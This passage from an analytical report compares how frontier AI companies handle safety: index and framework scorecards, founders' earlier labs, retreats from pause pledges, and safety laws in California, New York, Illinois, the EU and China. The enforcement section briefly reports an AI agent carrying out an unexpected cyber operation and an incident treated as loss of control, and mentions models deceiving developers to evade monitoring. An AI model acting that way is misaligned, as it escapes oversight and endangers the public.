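Four of the five later entrants had not published a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai, which had both promised one at the Seoul summit. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly better marks in this area than the other two because they have dedicated safety teams. Outsiders can't hold a company to rules it hasn't published, although a company can manage risks without publishing its rules, and Chinese companies must also follow binding regulations at home.

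The institute also found that the first labs and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause. But they wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, which fits the reasoning of the costly-restraint game.

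The grades barely reflect the retreat. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though reviewers criticised the company in the same edition for dropping its pause commitment. They also credited it with detailed thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. Because a single grade averages these strengths with the lost promise, it can stay stable even when a company drops its most important commitment. Zhu's comparison of framework versions had the same problem, since new commitments offset deleted ones.

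### Who does the grading

The institute that publishes the index is a campaigning organisation. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Endorsing the 2025 statement is one of the index's indicators, so a company can improve its evidence in the index by agreeing with the institute.

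Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also have serious worries about advanced AI. The panel members grade by judgement. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within an area and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate a score. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason and a source for each of their 480 answers.

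These views could favour the first labs without anyone intending it. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the institute all developed among people who worried about losing control of AI. A scorecard that gives a sixth of its weight to existential safety will suit companies that have always discussed the subject. But the panel did not reward talk very generously, since no company got above a D+ in that area.

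Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents others from training the safeguards out of its model, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download it. But Mistral received an F for the whole area that includes this indicator, and raising that grade to OpenAI's C would lift its overall score to 0.66 at most, still behind Z.ai and Alibaba. Open release also doesn't stop a company from publishing a framework, as Meta did while it was giving its Llama models away.

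Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check with a second scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and published their reasoning for every score. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

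The scorecards are only a partial check on one another because the Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's criteria for one of its six areas, although its own panel does the grading. Still, three teams with different methods all put OpenAI and Anthropic in the first two places. Google came third on the White House commitments and on the institute's index, but just behind Meta on its framework, which Stelling and colleagues marked down for phrases that leave the company free to decide later. The transparency index ranks companies quite differently, with IBM first.

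A company can also score well on any of these scorecards by writing a good policy, even if its conduct is poor. xAI's framework scored almost as high as Google's on identifying risks, and only Meta's scored higher on describing how a disaster might unfold. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking when xAI released it in July 2025, and that the final framework, published the next month, left out the thresholds.

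### Descent from the first labs

Many founders of the newer companies once worked at the older ones. Founders in the Stanford study said they had carried management habits from former employers. If people carry safety practices in the same way, companies founded by former employees of the first labs should score better than companies without such founders.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the moves of about 60 senior people among some 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre of the map, and it recruited heavily from Google Brain, where Dario Amodei and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had both worked. The table lists the founders' earlier employers beside each company's scores.

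| Company | Where founders had worked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2.66 on the safety index; 34% for its framework |
| Inflection | DeepMind, which Suleyman had co-founded | 37% on the White House commitments; no framework |
| xAI | Mostly Google and DeepMind | 0.65 on the safety index; 16% for its framework |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | 0.33 on the safety index; no framework |
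| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | Not scored |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Not scored |

Among these companies, those with shared origins do not tend to share practices. xAI and Mistral, whose founders came from the first labs, average 0.49 on the index, while the three Chinese entrants, whose founders did not, average 0.74. Only Anthropic's record supports the view that companies inherit norms through their founders.

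xAI is the most awkward example for anyone who expects founders' beliefs to shape a company. When it introduced itself in July 2023, most of its 12 founding members, including Elon Musk, had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. Musk had signed the pause letter in the same month in which he incorporated the new company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was its adviser. Few companies have begun with more public concern about AI, and by 2026 the index's reviewers could find no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

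Fletcher and Khan's explanation is that a practice carries over to a new company when a group that already follows it moves together, while a founder's previous employer predicts very little. The people who started Anthropic left OpenAI together over a disagreement about safety and brought an existing research programme with them, including Olah's work on what happens inside models, which became central to Anthropic's approach. xAI's founders had worked at several places on different problems and shared no such programme.

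The explanation fits the facts, though Fletcher and Khan devised it knowing how the companies had turned out. Thinking Machines could serve as a test. Its founding team included Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems at OpenAI, and John Schulman, who developed much of the method for training models on human feedback. People with relevant experience did move together, but mainly to build products, not in protest over safety. If the company scores well once someone grades it, expertise may be enough, but if it scores badly, Anthropic may be different because of why its founders left. Safe Superintelligence is harder to use as a test because it aims to solve the safety problem before selling anything, so it has little to describe in model cards.

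Some teams don't stay together long enough to test whether their early norms persist. In January 2026, three senior researchers at Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes their departure as part of a cutthroat contest for talent. Kyle Kosic had earlier left OpenAI to help found xAI and returned a year later.

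Staff moves after a company's founding may matter as much as its descent from an earlier company. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan see a general pattern in which safety-minded people leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded ones stay or come back. Deciding who is safety-minded takes judgement, which could be influenced by knowing where a person went. But if the pattern is real, Anthropic's high scores in 2026 may owe a good deal to people who chose it because of its reputation. That would still be a founder effect, but it would work through recruitment and weaken if the reputation did.

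### Early entry and its rivals

The index covers only nine companies, too few to estimate how much each of at least five plausible causes contributes. Matched comparisons can still show that some of these causes are not sufficient on their own.

On SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all have the resources of American technology giants, average about 19%. G42, xAI, Magic, Naver and Cohere average about 14%. Money may therefore help a little, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which were much smaller than any of the giants, scored around 15 points higher than those five.

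None of the three Chinese companies on the index has published a framework, so a company's country probably affects whether it publishes one. Country is a poor guide to the rest of a company's score. The American company xAI scored below China's Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has gone further than most governments in regulating AI.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release their main models openly, and all three score badly. But xAI keeps its strongest models on its own servers and scores no better. Open release may explain why a company skips some safeguards, such as monitoring users, but not why it releases a model without first publishing tests for dangerous abilities.

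**Closeness to the frontier** is much harder to separate from early entry, because the first three labs also have the strongest models. A developer with a leading model has more to test and attracts more attention from governments. The best evidence comes from companies whose position changed. xAI claimed to have the world's most capable model in July 2025 and published its card late. Meta published much fuller test results and rose on the index after training a model in 2026 that reached the company's own high-risk threshold. Being near the frontier evidently does not force a company to adopt the early practices, though it may give a willing company a reason to.

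Meta also changed its leadership in 2025, and the index's reviewers noticed a different attitude to severe risks afterwards. If a company founded in 2004 can move towards the first labs' practices under new leaders, a company's early habits are less binding than imprinting theory suggests.

The remaining evidence for an effect of early entry is the gap between the first three labs and xAI. xAI had money, American customers, closed models, a place near the frontier and founders from DeepMind, yet it scored far below all three. The obvious difference was that it had no period of work before the race began. But its owner also had unusual control over it and strong opinions about how other labs behaved, and we can't tell from one company whether the late start or the owner explains the low score.

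## Laws that make company practices compulsory

An owner can ignore an industry custom, but a law applies to a company regardless of who runs it or where its founders came from. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages between January 2027 and January 2028.

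California's legislators based much of their law on the companies' existing practices and acknowledged it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them gave the public enough consistent information. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeats this finding almost word for word.

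### What each law requires

The three state laws use the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A large frontier developer has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy.

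The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign it has to show compliance some other way. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

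| Early practice | Law | What a company must do | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| Safety framework | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with the description "in detail" | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
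| Safety framework | SB 315, from January 2028 | The same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers | As in New York |
| Safety framework | EU Code; fines possible since August 2026 | Keep a framework, review it yearly and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
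| Model card | All three state laws | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | All frontier developers | As above, for large developers only |
| Red-teaming and outside testing | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Describe the approach to outside testing and report how far outsiders took part | Large frontier developers | As above |
| Red-teaming and outside testing | SB 315, from January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Large frontier developers | As above |
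| Red-teaming and outside testing | EU Code | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exemptions | Signatories with systemic-risk models | As above |
| Pause commitment | EU Code | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed | Signatories with systemic-risk models | As above |
| Staged release | None | – | – | – |

SB 53 makes it easier to start with a limited test release. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so the company does not have to publish a report at that stage.

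None of the state laws requires a pause either. However, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so a company that had promised to pause would have to keep the promise or revise it first. The EU Code goes further. Under the commitment reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, signatories judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria they choose themselves, and decide whether to go on developing or selling it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

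### What the laws leave to the company

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, security, incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", and the text doesn't require them to be strict. A company must report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its tests, but it seems it could lawfully report that they took no part.

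The compulsory part of the model card is also modest and takes little effort to write. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The law adopts the model card's format but not its central idea, which was to report results separately for different groups of people. Most developers on Hugging Face also use the format without reporting results this way.

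The computing threshold may matter more than any of these gaps. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The legal count may be higher than Kaplan's because it includes computing used on any earlier model that the developer modified. If it is not, the state laws require no transparency report for some of the strongest models in the world, and a system card published for one of them is still evidence of a voluntary norm. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

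The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). At that rate, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of turnover under the EU's rules would be $600 million. In the earlier payoff tables, a fine protects a costly restraint only if it exceeds what a company gains by abandoning that restraint. A $1 million fine would rarely exceed the value of releasing a leading model a month early, though one decision could involve several violations.

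### How California's text became the model

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The California State Assembly's analysis records that legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Another analysis from the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Instead of having to publish their risk assessments of models used internally, companies now send confidential summaries to the state.

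New York's legislature passed a different kind of bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill also counted some distilled models as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million, which would have partly closed the gap left by a threshold based on the number of computing operations.

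None of this remains in the amended law. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The governor signed the law in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both cover the same ten subjects as SB 53, in the same order.

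The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the law a blueprint for other states. Its influence looks like a founder effect among legislatures, since the first law to pass shaped the later ones and, in New York, displaced a stricter design that the legislature had already approved. Companies also had an interest in similar laws, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice.

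Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure towards verification. From 2028, an auditor with no financial stake in the company must examine its compliance every year, with access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them. The audit tests whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Compulsory certification of management systems had no significant effect on accidents in the chemical industry, and these audits could have the same weakness.

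### A floor, or the first labs' choices

The case for these laws is that they stop a practice from disappearing. The first labs' pledges did not bind newcomers that had never made them, whereas SB 53 applies to any company that grows large enough. Publishing also puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to publish too. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who considers it arguably a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

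xAI's record supports the argument up to a point. In Zhu's comparison, the framework that xAI published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one. Its next revision, in June 2026, weakened or removed 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. The law seems to have helped keep a framework in place at a company with little apparent enthusiasm for one, but it did not protect the contents.

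One objection is that the laws fix the first labs' choices. They define a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without human supervision, and escape from human control. A large developer that preferred to focus on more common harms, as Cohere's framework does, would now have to write a document about the dangers that worried Anthropic and METR. People who think those dangers are the most important will see this as the point of the law, while critics who think the AI safety movement has crowded out other concerns will see it as a reason to object.

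Another objection is that companies may still weaken their own rules. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but sets no standard for the justification. As written, the law would allow a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to 30 days later. Zhu proposes also requiring companies to list every change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker.

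The duty to follow one's own framework may even discourage strong promises. Vague rules are hard to break, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write vague ones. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, argues that Anthropic did something like this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could drop that policy's pause commitment in February 2026 without changing its compliance document. Zhu found that Anthropic had updated the compliance document several times by July and withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the document's list of changes against them.

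There is a reasonable case for keeping some promises in a second document outside the law, because a company might never publish an ambitious or experimental commitment if a state could fine it for falling short. By the same reasoning, though, the compulsory document would contain only the promises the company is sure it can keep.

Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In American accounting, a private board of experts writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check companies against the rules. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so someone from the first labs also helped shape this alternative.

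### The first year of enforcement

The first disputes were about what companies' own rules meant. In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its users' or developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own rules, and unclear drafting would probably help the company's defence.

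The duty to justify changes has had little visible effect. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June revision, although since January the law had required one for material changes. xAI might have published a justification that Zhu's method did not count, but a reader would have had trouble finding it. Across the industry, unannounced changes did not become less common after the duty took effect.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the incident-reporting rules. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Legislators added this condition to some categories while revising the bill. The attack injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on some other ground, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its monitoring. New York and Illinois copied the definition. These laws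 therefore leave out many near misses, which are often the most useful warnings.

In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Inadequate safeguards alone violate SB 53 only if the company had promised better ones in its framework, so the case may show more about how far courts will judge safety directly than about the new disclosure rules. The public cannot see most of the state's other work, because incident reports are confidential and the first public summary is not due until January 2027.

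In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2026. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the new powers arrived days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The Commission has said that it prefers to use private "technical compliance dialogues" first and that little would change in August. These dialogues may improve testing, but they don't let outsiders see whether a company has had to change anything.

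Some later entrants have nevertheless signed the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral alongside the first labs, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Mistral has published no safety framework, but it must give one to the AI Office if it offers a model with systemic risk. Its failing grade on the AI Safety Index may therefore reflect a failure to publish rules as much as a lack of them.

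The Code also gives legal recognition to an existing habit. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories can skip independent evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Google had used the same reasoning when it relied on its tests of one Gemini model to clear another. The Code improves on this by requiring companies to demonstrate the similarity rather than assert it.

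### Government control of release

The state laws mostly regulate documents. In 2026 the federal government began to control releases as well, largely without legislation. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis describes these events, along with the limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as a licensing system in practice.

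Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, but it did not choose the June withdrawal. No statute requires staged release, yet it had become compulsory for any company the administration decided to approach. This rule is stricter than anything in SB 53 and less predictable. Companies can read California's law and plan for it, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Because the practice depends on one administration's discretion, it can also end when that administration leaves office.

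Bills before Congress would write this control into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
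- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power comes closest to a compulsory version of Anthropic's old pause commitment. Because the limits would apply to competing American companies at the same time, they would address the objection that a company pausing alone only loses ground to its domestic rivals, but not the objection that Chinese developers would carry on.

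None of the three bills is law, and each would need President Trump's signature. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could remove the minimum requirements as well as raise them.

### China's binding rules

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, have required approval-like steps before release. A company whose public service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have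 also had to label AI-generated content, one of the few duties that resemble a promise American companies made at the White House.

A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political ones and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

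The authorities chose these numerical pass marks, and none of the Western laws above contains any. They mostly measure a different kind of safety. The document tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A Chinese company can therefore test its model extensively, satisfy its regulator and still have nothing to publish that would raise its score on the AI Safety Index.

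Institutional theory predicts that organisations will come to resemble others under the same coercive pressures. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are all subject to Chinese rules, which give them a reason to resemble one another regardless of what OpenAI or Anthropic does. Z.ai promised a safety framework at Seoul and never published one, as one would expect if the domestic rules carry more weight than an international pledge. But the theory can't fully explain the three companies' low scores, because xAI and Mistral did no better without a similar regulator.

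The Chinese rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to every use of a model's parameters. American law might apply to some Chinese models used in the United States. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in New York, and Alibaba's revenue is far above the Act's $500 million threshold. Whether Alibaba had duties under the Act would depend mainly on whether it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
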